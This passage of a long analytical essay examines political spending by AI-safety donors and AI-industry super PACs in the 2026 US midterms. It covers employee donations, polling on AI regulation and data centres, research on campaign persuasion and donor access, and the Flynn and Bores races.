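| Effective number of donors | 3.0 | Between 1.9 and about 6 for the nonprofit; unknown for the super PACs | Unknown |
| Super PAC money with no named source | Little, apart from Building the Future's $2.5M | About 86% | Unknown |
| What its nonprofit does | Receives money from the super PAC | Sends money to the super PACs | Raises money alongside the super PAC |

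### What AI-company employees gave directly to candidates

Employees at the leading AI companies also gave hard money. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations to campaigns, worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them appeared to work on safety. The totals are approximate because the FEC lists only donors whose gifts reach $200, and donors' stated employers can be out of date. One donor's $17,500 appeared under OpenAI, which the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024.

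This money is much less concentrated than the super PACs' funds. The average Anthropic donor gave a little over $12,500, so there were about 70 donors. The three largest gave $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, about 32 percent of the total. The effective number of donors is therefore between 12 and 21, depending on how evenly the others gave. That is at least four times the effective number for Leading the Future.

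Contribution limits explain much of the difference. Because the limit is $7,000 per candidate, the person who gave $146,000 must have supported at least 21 campaigns. The median Anthropic donor gave $6,500 in total. The nurse in the earlier example couldn't afford that, but tens of thousands of Americans could, and a rival candidate can realistically hope to find some of them.

The donors still had similar jobs and similar opinions. Anthropic employees gave $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind that state's AI safety law. Together, Bores and Wiener got about a third of the money. People at Coefficient Giving and at research groups connected with effective altruism also donated to both. A campaign can spend such money on staff or rallies as well as ads. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and has worked for both campaigns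 and super PACs, thinks candidates prefer it because they control it.

The $880,000 from Anthropic employees is about 3 percent of what Public First's super PACs spent, although it covers only the period up to March. PaidForPolitics reports that Anthropic's employee-funded committee, AnthroPAC, had raised $119,019 by the spring and had given campaigns $62,000 by November. Google's equivalent committee gave $893,000, Amazon's $859,000 and Microsoft's $587,000, while OpenAI doesn't have one.

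## What polls and ballot measures show about public support

Safety donors are few, but many believe that most Americans agree with them. Daniel Eth's case for Public First depends on this being true, because he expects the group's money to help politicians do what voters already want. He is right that voters want AI rules. It is less clear whether they share safety donors' priorities. In November, their clearest verdict was on data centres, an issue Eth didn't expect Public First to take up.

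### Support for AI rules

One of the most careful surveys is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June and July 2026, the centre asked 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent answered "too little" and 8 percent "too much". Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but 58 percent of them also answered "too little".

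People can easily support more regulation when it seems to have no drawbacks, so some pollsters present a tradeoff. In a Gallup poll, 80 percent of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a summary of such polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen, gives the party split in Gallup's 2025 data. A Fox News poll had a similar result when it asked registered voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

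| | Sample | Choice | Result | Support for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | Too little regulation, or too much | 68–8 | Democrats 80%, independents 61%, Republicans 58% |
| Vigers and Lall | National sample of adults, 2025 | Safety rules, or faster development | 80–9 | Democrats 88%, independents 79%, Republicans 79% |
| Balara | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Protecting the public, or promoting innovation | 80–19 | Democrats 83%, independents 82%, Republicans 77% |

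Donors who favor light regulation often argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that voters still preferred rules when asked directly about that trade-off.

The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked the most detailed questions. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models and no regulation, voters chose standards by 78 percent to 8. This result is weak evidence about the actual dispute, because the "no regulation" option put all the responsibility on users, and even Leading the Future says it supports federal regulation. The margins were smaller but still large on two other questions, which offered alternatives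 closer to what the industry might prefer. Voters chose government-led standards over company-led ones by 62 to 24, and required reviews over voluntary ones by 65 to 22.

The same voters preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%, so people who want to stop AI development altogether can't claim majority support either.

None of these questions mentioned a downside that people would notice in their own lives, and mentioning one can change their answers. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent when the pollsters added that the centre would raise energy bills by $5 a month. A donor who favours light regulation could reasonably ask how many people would still want strict AI rules if the rules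 delayed a new medicine. In the spring, 57 percent of the Annenberg panel expected AI to help medical research, by far the highest share for any of the 13 areas in the survey.

Many people who want regulation also doubt that the government can do it well. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67 percent of adults have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, this share rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, so people probably had the current president in mind when they answered.

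### Should federal law override the states?

The donors' main legislative fight is over preemption, and both sides can cite polling that supports them. When the Annenberg researchers asked in the spring who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent the states, which could be read as support for a single national rulebook. But a third of respondents weren't sure, a large share given that the question is central to a campaign costing tens of millions of dollars.

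The AI Policy Institute asked about preemption more directly. Half of its respondents would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely. Only 16 percent of all respondents and 20 percent of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI.

The two polls are compatible, because a person can want Congress to lead and still want New York to act while Congress does nothing. The largest group, half of voters, would let states act in the meantime, which is close to Public First's stated position that Congress shouldn't freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Leading the Future could also accept that answer if Congress passed a law. Until it does, 70 percent of voters want states to keep some authority, and taking that authority away is the least popular position either network has backed. A poll by someone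 with no interest in the outcome would be better evidence, but the margin is too wide for question wording alone to explain.

### How much voters care

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters in November vary widely. In the exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to NBC figures that Gage cites. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found after the election that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

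Both numbers can be right, because the exit pollsters asked about AI directly and let voters call any number of issues a major factor. Far fewer people will name AI if they can pick only one issue, because many will choose the economy instead. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters, most said the economy or the state of democracy was the top issue facing the country.

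The exit poll is also weaker evidence of public support for AI regulation than it looks. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) both describe the answers as about AI data centres. Someone who voted with their electricity bill in mind would count towards the 56 percent even if they had never considered whether OpenAI should have to report safety incidents.

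Reason argues that questions that ask voters for their single most important issue undercount the backlash. Only 3 percent of voters in NBC's October poll named AI data centres, but many more named the cost of living, and people's main objection to data centres is higher electricity prices. The argument is fair, but it also makes the backlash look more like a complaint about prices than a demand for AI safety.

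Before the election, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to say in their own words which issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Economic issues came first with 29 percent, followed by government ethics and reform with 9 percent and immigration with 7. Fewer than 4 percent named AI.

The most awkward poll result for safety donors is that few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27 percent thought extinction likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so about 2 percent both expected extinction and prioritised AI. Roughly two-thirds of the 6 percent who prioritised AI therefore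 didn't think extinction likely and presumably had other worries, although rounding makes this a loose estimate.

Safety donors can interpret this in their favour. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of voters' anger before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. People often ignore a danger until it affects them, and for a danger like extinction that would be too late. This argument supports warning voters, but it doesn't show that they have already asked for what the donors are paying for.

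### The votes on data centres

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres, nearly half of them in Ohio. Opponents of development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments. Reason counts two industry wins, but the other published tallies show one.

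A local vote is in some ways better evidence than a poll, because voters have to turn out and live with the result. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that both Democratic and Republican areas had voted for restrictions, with little difference between them. Consistent with this, CBS's exit polls found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community, though most of them still voted Republican.

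The 40-to-1 score exaggerates the opposition. Data centre regulation wasn't on most ballots (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026), and a town that welcomes a data centre has little reason to vote on banning one. Counting the 13 failed proposals doesn't correct for this, because in many places opponents can force a public vote on a project officials have already approved. National polls give a better idea of the balance. In the Annenberg survey, 61 percent of adults opposed a local data centre by the summer, and a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cited in September put opposition at 70 percent.

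Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points in four months among the Annenberg panel, while opinion on AI regulation hardly moved. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) recorded a rise from 42 to 63 percent since December 2025. If voters saw data centers and AI regulation as one issue, support for regulation should have risen too, though it was already high and had less room to grow.

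The AI Policy Institute makes the best case that they are connected. In its polling, 57 percent would ban a data centre built under no AI-specific rules, but support for a ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. The institute concludes that voters object to data centres without rules. But the safeguards in the question included worker protections as well as measures against extreme risks, so the result can't show which of them lowered support for a ban. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 72 percent of people asked about their objections cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026).

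### Which dangers voters put first

When a pollster brings up the dangers that safety donors fear most, voters agree that those dangers need attention. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82 percent said companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show it can be controlled. These were agree-or-disagree questions, which tend to produce high numbers because many people agree with any reasonable-sounding statement. A smaller majority, 59 percent, backed a more concrete measure, national-security testing of the most capable models.

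When people rank their worries or describe them in their own words, catastrophe usually comes well below everyday harms. In the Politico poll, 29 percent said their biggest concern about AI was higher electricity costs, 24 percent said blackouts and 21 percent said job losses. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, one in ten voters describing AI in their own words called it dangerous or said they were afraid of it, down from 16 percent in 2023, and just 1 percent mentioned science-fiction fears. According to Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, participants in another study who rated 16 concerns worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

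The Annenberg researchers asked about 13 areas of life and found the most pessimism about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. They didn't ask about extinction or weapons, so the survey doesn't show how those would have ranked. Support for government action against AI job losses rose from 43 percent of Americans in 2023 to 72 percent in January 2026, according to two Ipsos surveys compared in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*.

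The donors' priorities overlap with the public's. A law that makes companies test their models and report accidents might catch a model that helps scammers as well as one that helps terrorists. But it would do nothing about electricity bills and probably little about jobs. A nurse who tells a pollster that the government has done too little about AI may be thinking of her hospital's staffing, so Public First can't assume she supports its bill. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which campaign on who controls AI, may be closer to what worries people, since authoritarian control came high in that ranking.

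### What voters think of the money

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 80 percent of adults said that people who give a lot of money to campaigns have too much influence over members of Congress, and 72 percent wanted limits on how much individuals and organisations can spend on campaigns. Republicans and Democrats gave very similar answers. When Pew asked in July 2026 what candidates should discuss, government ethics was the second most common answer, ahead of immigration and healthcare.

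Pollsters have asked much less about AI-funded groups, so it is hard to say whether voters would think better of Anthropic's money than of money from OpenAI's investors, or could tell the two apart. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. That doesn't suggest much goodwill towards any AI company, including one that asks for regulation.

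Roughly as many people want limits on campaign spending as want more AI regulation, which is a problem for safety donors who rely on public opinion. A donor can consistently answer that she would vote for such limits too and is only using the system as it stands. But she can then no longer treat majority support for AI regulation as permission for her spending, because a majority also wants such spending limited.

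### Does a popular cause make the money legitimate?

Public support matters most to people who, like Lawrence Lessig, worry that politicians depend on funders instead of voters. The best-known evidence on this comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), they studied 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90 percent of the population. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

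Middle-income people's opinions predicted policy fairly well when Gilens and Page considered them alone. But when they included the affluent and interest groups in the same model, the apparent effect of middle-income opinion almost disappeared. Its coefficient was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Ordinary people still often got what they wanted because they often wanted the same things as the affluent, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence".

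They also found that the government is slow to change policy. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. So 80 percent support for AI safety rules doesn't guarantee that Congress will pass any.

Other researchers think the result is weaker evidence of the power of the rich than many readers assumed. In "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or about 90 percent. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Peter Enns had argued in 2015 that if the two groups' opinions mostly rise and fall together, policy will look much the same whichever group politicians follow.

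Gilens replies that counting majorities hides large differences in how strongly each group supports a policy. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he looked only at questions where support among affluent and middle-income people differed by at least 10 points. Policy on those questions followed the preferences of the affluent and hardly responded to those of the middle.

Neither side in this debate studied billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is closer to the nurse's income than to Marc Andreessen's. The data also end before super PACs existed. They are still useful for AI because they distinguish getting the policy most people want from getting it because most people want it, which safety donors sometimes treat as the same thing. If the public changed its mind, a politician who depends on voters would change course, but a donor who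 believes that AI could kill everyone would still have strong reason to keep paying, as would one who believes that regulation will hand the future to China.

Defenders of safety donors can reasonably argue that, because so few voters put AI among their top issues, a legislator who ignores the majority on AI risks very little, while one who follows it may face attacks from a rich super PAC. Money that protects her helps a popular policy pass despite opposition from other rich people, whereas money spent to override state laws while Congress has nothing to replace them promotes a policy that 16 percent of voters want. Treating the two as equivalent because both come from millionaires would ignore what voters have told pollsters about their own interests.

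But many policies are popular, and Congress has time for only a few of them. Most Americans also want the government to protect jobs from AI, keep data centres away from their homes and limit campaign spending. Public First's donors chose to back rules for the most powerful models. Donors who favour light regulation can also find popular causes, since most people expect AI to help medical research and would like the federal government to take the lead. A small group of donors can therefore support only popular policies and still decide which ones Congress hears about.

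This objection seems right about priorities. Voters didn't ask candidates to put AI catastrophe ahead of jobs or electricity bills, and wealthy donors are a large part of why candidates heard so much about it. The defence is stronger on preemption, because the donors' opponents were trying to remove rules that most voters want to keep, at least until Congress writes its own.

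## What experiments show that campaign money buys

Donors can decide what Congress hears about only if their money influences voters or legislators. Both people who fear rule by the rich and safety donors who hope to offset the industry's influence assume that it does. Political scientists have found that ads and canvassing change few votes just before a general election, though they can change more in primaries and in races for obscure offices. There is less evidence that donors get politicians' attention, but it is more troubling. These studies all predate the AI super PACs, so applying them to the 2026 campaigns takes some guesswork.

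### Voters in general elections

Election results alone can't show what an ad achieved, because donors often back candidates who would have won anyway. In field experiments, researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which voters a real campaign contacts, then comparing the choices of those voters with the choices of voters it didn't contact.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 40 such experiments and ran nine more with Working America, a door-to-door canvassing group. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, doorstep conversations, and online and television ads. When they contacted voters within two months of a general election, the average effect on which candidate people chose was about zero. The best guess from the original 40 experiments is that a campaign persuades one voter in 800, and the evidence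 allows for at most one in 175.

The likely reason is party loyalty. Most people vote for their usual party, and by autumn they have already heard what they will remember about the candidates. Earlier messages can work, but the effect fades. In an experiment with Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas, early television ads raised his support by about 5 points, but the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 6 points among the people they reached in late August. When researchers surveyed the same people closer to the election, they found no remaining effect.

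Campaigns seem to do better when they face an opponent with an unusually unpopular position and spend heavily on finding the voters who would object to it. Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters were persuadable, then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017). A safety group could try this approach against a legislator who voted to override state AI laws with nothing to replace them. But its canvassers would have to talk about AI, which most of the super PACs' ads have avoided.

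Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested individual ads over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed 34,000 people one or two of 49 real campaign ads, or a car insurance ad for comparison, and then surveyed them. On average, a campaign ad moved opinion of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved people's intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. Attack ads and positive ads worked about equally well, and super PACs' ads did no better than the candidates' own.

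This experiment measured the effect of one extra viewing in a race where everyone already knew the candidates. A gain of 0.7 points per viewing would become enormous if it built up over dozens of viewings and lasted until election day, but a survey taken straight after the ad can't show whether it does. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing a whole campaign, an $8.9 million digital effort against Donald Trump in 2020 that showed each targeted voter an average of 754 ads. Overall turnout didn't change. People who leaned towards Joe Biden became slightly more likely to vote and people who leaned towards Trump slightly less, by under half a point each. The study measured turnout but not vote choice. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured vote share by comparing precincts that a digital campaign had targeted with precincts it hadn't, and also found only a small effect.

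### Television and unfamiliar candidates

Only two of the experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected from the last two months of a general election involved television, and both were too imprecise to detect an effect of a few tenths of a point. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw 2022) fills much of this gap with non-experimental data on more than 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018. It follows counties over time and compares neighbouring counties in the same state but different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of ads.

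| Office | Points of vote share gained by airing 100 more ads than the other side | Voters who couldn't place the candidates on a liberal–conservative scale |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 15% |
| Senator | 0.04–0.06 | 37% |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | – |
| House member | 0.08–0.09 | 47% |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | – |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | – |

An ad has more effect when voters know less about the candidate. Nearly everyone has an opinion of the people running for president, but almost half of those surveyed couldn't say whether their House candidates were liberal or conservative. A single ad may supply much of what these voters know about a candidate. Sides and colleagues also checked whether ads worked by getting one party's supporters to the polls. If so, an ad for a Senate candidate should have helped the party's other candidates too. The researchers found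 little sign of that, so the ads seem to have worked mostly by changing people's minds.

Even so, changing the vote in a House race takes a lot of ads. In a race with 300,000 voters, a candidate whose side aired 1,000 more ads than the other in the last two months would gain roughly 2,500 to 2,700 votes. Most of those votes would come from the opponent, so the margin would change by nearly 2 points. That could decide a close race, but a lead of 1,000 ads is unusual, since the average county saw only about 400 House ads from each party.

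The researchers estimated that a vote costs around $200 in Senate races, compared with $365 in presidential races. At that rate, the engineer's $1 million could win a Senate candidate about 5,000 votes if nobody spent money in response. The effect depends on how many more ads one side runs than the other, so two super PACs that match each other ad for ad would gain almost nothing.

These figures exclude primaries, where the two main AI networks spent most of their money. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points among the people they spoke to, nearly three times the average in other primary experiments. The gain was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but that estimate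 was uncertain enough that chance could explain it. A group would have to reach most of the electorate to move the result by that much, and a television ad may do less than a conversation.

Coppock and colleagues found no sign that ads work better in primaries. The later *Errata* gives the difference as 0.123 points on the five-point scale in favour of general-election ads, a gap that could be due to chance. But the primary ads they tested were for presidential candidates such as Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, whom voters already knew well. A House primary between two state legislators is more like the Philadelphia race.

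Rich groups can also get more out of their ads by testing them first. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed a large archive of campaigns' own randomised ad tests, covering every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022. Some ads worked better than others, but it was hard to predict which. Testing therefore mainly benefits campaigns that can afford both to run the tests and to air the winning ad widely.

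### Getting a meeting

Money can influence a legislator without changing anyone's vote if it gets the donor a meeting. It is hard to show that donations lead to meetings, because donors tend to support politicians who agree with them and would probably have met them anyway.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment on the effect of being identified as a donor. In the summer of 2013, the liberal advocacy group CREDO Action was seeking co-sponsors for a House bill banning a chemical, and it agreed to let researchers vary its meeting requests. It emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who hadn't yet sponsored the bill. Each email asked the office to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices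 called these people "local campaign donors", while those to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The emails were otherwise identical.

| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, and that difference could be chance, but they were more often offered meetings with senior people. Eight of the 64 offices offered the donors a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, while three of the 127 offered one to the constituents. These numbers are small, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker for meetings with members themselves, where the gap would arise by chance 7 percent of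 the time.

The emails didn't include the visitors' names, the amounts they had given or any claim that they had supported that particular member. In a short summary of the experiment, Kalla and Broockman invite readers to imagine how much more easily big donors can get a hearing. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

The experiment also can't show why the offices responded as they did. Staff may have hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors knew more about the issue or cared more. They may have wanted to keep the visitors from giving to an opponent, the motive closest to the fear that deterrent spending relies on. The experiment doesn't show that the meetings changed policy either. Nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, but the share was the same whether or not their offices knew about the donations, and the House never voted on the bill.

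In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez used public-records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access to local government. But the law requires officials to answer such requests, while members of Congress can choose whom they meet. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding about Congress, though it is a good reason not to assume that donors get special treatment everywhere.

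### Telling voters who paid

Donors may also gain by keeping their distance from the candidate. In an experiment by Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov, people saw the same ad attacking a fictional candidate, with either no sponsor, his opponent as sponsor, or a made-up group called "Citizens for a Better State Government" as sponsor. The group's ad worked best. Washington Monthly's *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective* (2012) explains that the unknown group spared the opponent the backlash he faced for sponsoring the attack himself, and that people didn't find the group more convincing. The super PACs in the 2016 experiments had no such advantage, perhaps because people already had firm views of both presidential candidates.

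In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky tested whether information about a group's donors would weaken its ad. Participants saw an attack ad from an unknown group, and some also received information about the interests behind it, in varying amounts and formats. Those who learned about the donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate. Dowling and Wichowsky concluded that voters may discount a group's ad when they know more about who paid for it.

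Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler reached a similar conclusion in a survey experiment published in 2015. They varied whether a candidate or a group had sponsored a fictional ad, whether the group's donors were large or small, and whether people learned about the donors from a news report or from the ad itself. An unknown group's ad worked better than a candidate's, but once people learned about the group's donors, the two worked about equally well. Disclosure did not favor groups with small donors over groups with large ones.

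That last result suggests that naming donors weakens a group's ads even when the donors are ordinary people, which counts against the expectation that voters punish concentrated money in particular. The experiment is an imperfect test of Guardrails Alliance's hope of making AI-industry money unpopular, because the AI industry may provoke a stronger reaction than the donors to a fictional group.

Voters may not learn much from committee names such as "Think Big". Lesenyie compared disclosure rules in randomised experiments. An ad that named only the group usually had the same effect as an ad with no disclosure. Many people rejected the argument when they didn't find the sponsor credible.

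In all these experiments, researchers showed people information about the sponsor, whereas few voters look up a filing. Leading the Future's disclosure of its main donors therefore mattered mostly because journalists and opponents could repeat their names. Opponents of Public First could name Anthropic or Dario Amodei, but not the unnamed people behind most of its election ads. This anonymity kept voters uninformed and, if the experiments are a good guide, probably also protected the ads from some of the scepticism that Leading the Future's ads faced.

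The effect in real elections may be smaller. People in a survey react to an ad they have just seen, often about a candidate they have never heard of. In a general election, voters may care so much about the candidate's party that learning about the donors changes few votes.

### Ads can cancel out, but meetings add up

In the earlier worked example, the legislator expects attack ads to lower her vote share by 4 points. That is far too pessimistic for a House general election. Sides and colleagues estimate that moving from an extreme disadvantage in advertising to an equally extreme advantage would change a candidate's vote share by only about 0.9 points. If backing a popular AI bill gained her 2 points, she could face the attack ads and still gain votes overall without help from safety donors.

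The 2-point gain from the bill is also an invented figure. Few voters put AI first, so the bill might gain her only half a point, and then even a weak attack could matter. Attacks are also more dangerous in a primary, where persuasion works better and she has no party label to protect her. Safety donors therefore have a better argument for defending legislators in primaries than for buying ads in the last weeks of a general election.

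None of these experiments measured whether a super PAC's threat changes how politicians vote, so the evidence for that still comes from cases such as the crypto industry's 2024 campaign. But if politicians do overestimate the effect of ads, a promise of help can reassure them even if the ads would persuade hardly anyone. The evidence on persuasion therefore doesn't refute this part of the safety donors' argument.

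However, exaggerated fear of ads makes the balance harder to get right. Suppose the industry's ads would take 1 point from the legislator and the safety group's would win back half a point. The net loss of half a point is too small to outweigh a bill worth 1 point to her. But if she thinks ads are four times as powerful as they are, the loss looks like 2 points and she opposes the bill. Donors could respond by spending more. They could also show her the research, which would cost almost nothing, though an average effect may not reassure a politician who has just watched a colleague lose.

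Access is a bigger problem for the argument that safety donors offset industry donors. Opposing ad campaigns can cancel each other out, but every private meeting uses some of a legislator's limited time. Suppose she has ten half-hours a month for outsiders, and industry donors take two. If safety donors take another two, she hears a better range of views on AI, but everyone else now competes for six half-hours instead of eight.

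This problem applies to safety donors as well as to the industry. The visitors in the congressional experiment were activists who wanted stricter regulation of something they considered dangerous, so they resemble safety donors more than venture capital partners. Their emails called them campaign donors, not super PAC funders, so the closest match in the AI dispute is the hard money that Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave directly to candidates. Those gifts are small by super PAC standards, but they may be at least as effective at getting the donors a meeting.

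Safety donors can answer that legislators need to hear about the risks of AI from someone, and that technology companies will get meetings regardless because they employ lobbyists and experts and bring jobs to a district. This is a fair reason for legislators to hear from safety researchers, but a weaker reason for researchers to get access because they gave money. Donors who wanted only to cancel out attack ads could pay for a legislator's defence and turn down private meetings, or at least publish what they asked for in them.

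## What happened in the races where AI money was spent

Donors worried about AI and other catastrophic risks first spent heavily on a House race in 2022, when nobody in the AI industry was spending against them. They spent the most on a 2026 race in Manhattan, after an industry group had threatened a candidate. By November 2026, groups on both sides were spending in dozens of races. These races offer some evidence on whether one donor's money frees a candidate from another's threats, which the experiments couldn't test.

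### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Oregon gained a sixth congressional district after the 2020 census, and many Democrats ran for the seat in the May 2022 primary. One of them, Carrick Flynn, had never held office. He had grown up poor in rural Oregon and worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness at research institutes in Oxford and Washington. Effective altruists in other states, who knew him much better than people in the district did, gave much of the money donated directly to his campaign.

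Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, supplied nearly all the money for Protect Our Future, a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, added about $1 million, although it normally saves its money for beating Republicans. Bankman-Fried gave House Majority PAC $6 million the same year. The group said that backing Flynn would help keep a Democratic majority, and nobody has shown that the gift influenced its decision. Several of Flynn's rivals jointly condemned the intervention, and Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, called it wrong.

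Andrea Salinas, a state legislator with strong local support, won with about 37 percent of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18 percent, or roughly 13,000 votes. Protect Our Future had spent around $800 for each vote Flynn received.

The money probably helped. The candidate, a newcomer, finished ahead of several people with longer records in local politics, which fits the finding that persuasion works best in primaries where voters don't know the candidates. But the spending also became one of the main things people knew about him. Residents complained about seeing his ads constantly, and his rivals asked what a crypto billionaire wanted from an Oregon congressman.

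The ads mostly told Flynn's life story, so voters had trouble learning from them why the money was being spent. Protect Our Future's declared cause was preventing pandemics, and Flynn campaigned on that too. AI hardly came up, although it had been a large part of his career. Flynn said he had never met Bankman-Fried and had no plans to help the crypto industry. That may well have been true, but voters who saw $10 million spent without a clear explanation still had good reason to suspect an ordinary business motive.

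The offsetting argument can't justify this spending, because no industry group was attacking Flynn over AI or pandemics or had threatened his rivals. In the earlier worked example, this means *t* was zero and one man tried to make *c* very large. If Flynn had won, he would have owed a larger share of his support to a single donor than almost any other member of Congress did. That donor's company collapsed six months after the primary.

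### Why Leading the Future chose Alex Bores

In *Alex Bores*, an article for *The Nation*, Bores (2026) recalls learning on November 16, 2025 that Leading the Future had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later, the network raised the planned amount to at least $10 million. According to Bores, its founders said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

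They disagreed with Bores over policy less than one might expect from the sum they spent. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the final version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

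That explanation looks incomplete, because Leading the Future spent nothing to stop Micah Lasher, Bores's main rival. Lasher also sat in the state assembly and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and unlike Bores, he supported a moratorium on new data centres. After the primary, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that the network might have done better to support Bores. His post was quoted in an article on the website of Encode, an AI safety group.

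The choice makes more sense as deterrent spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*) that the network wanted politicians to know it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know it would support anyone who did. Both groups could send these messages even if the two candidates didn't differ much on AI.

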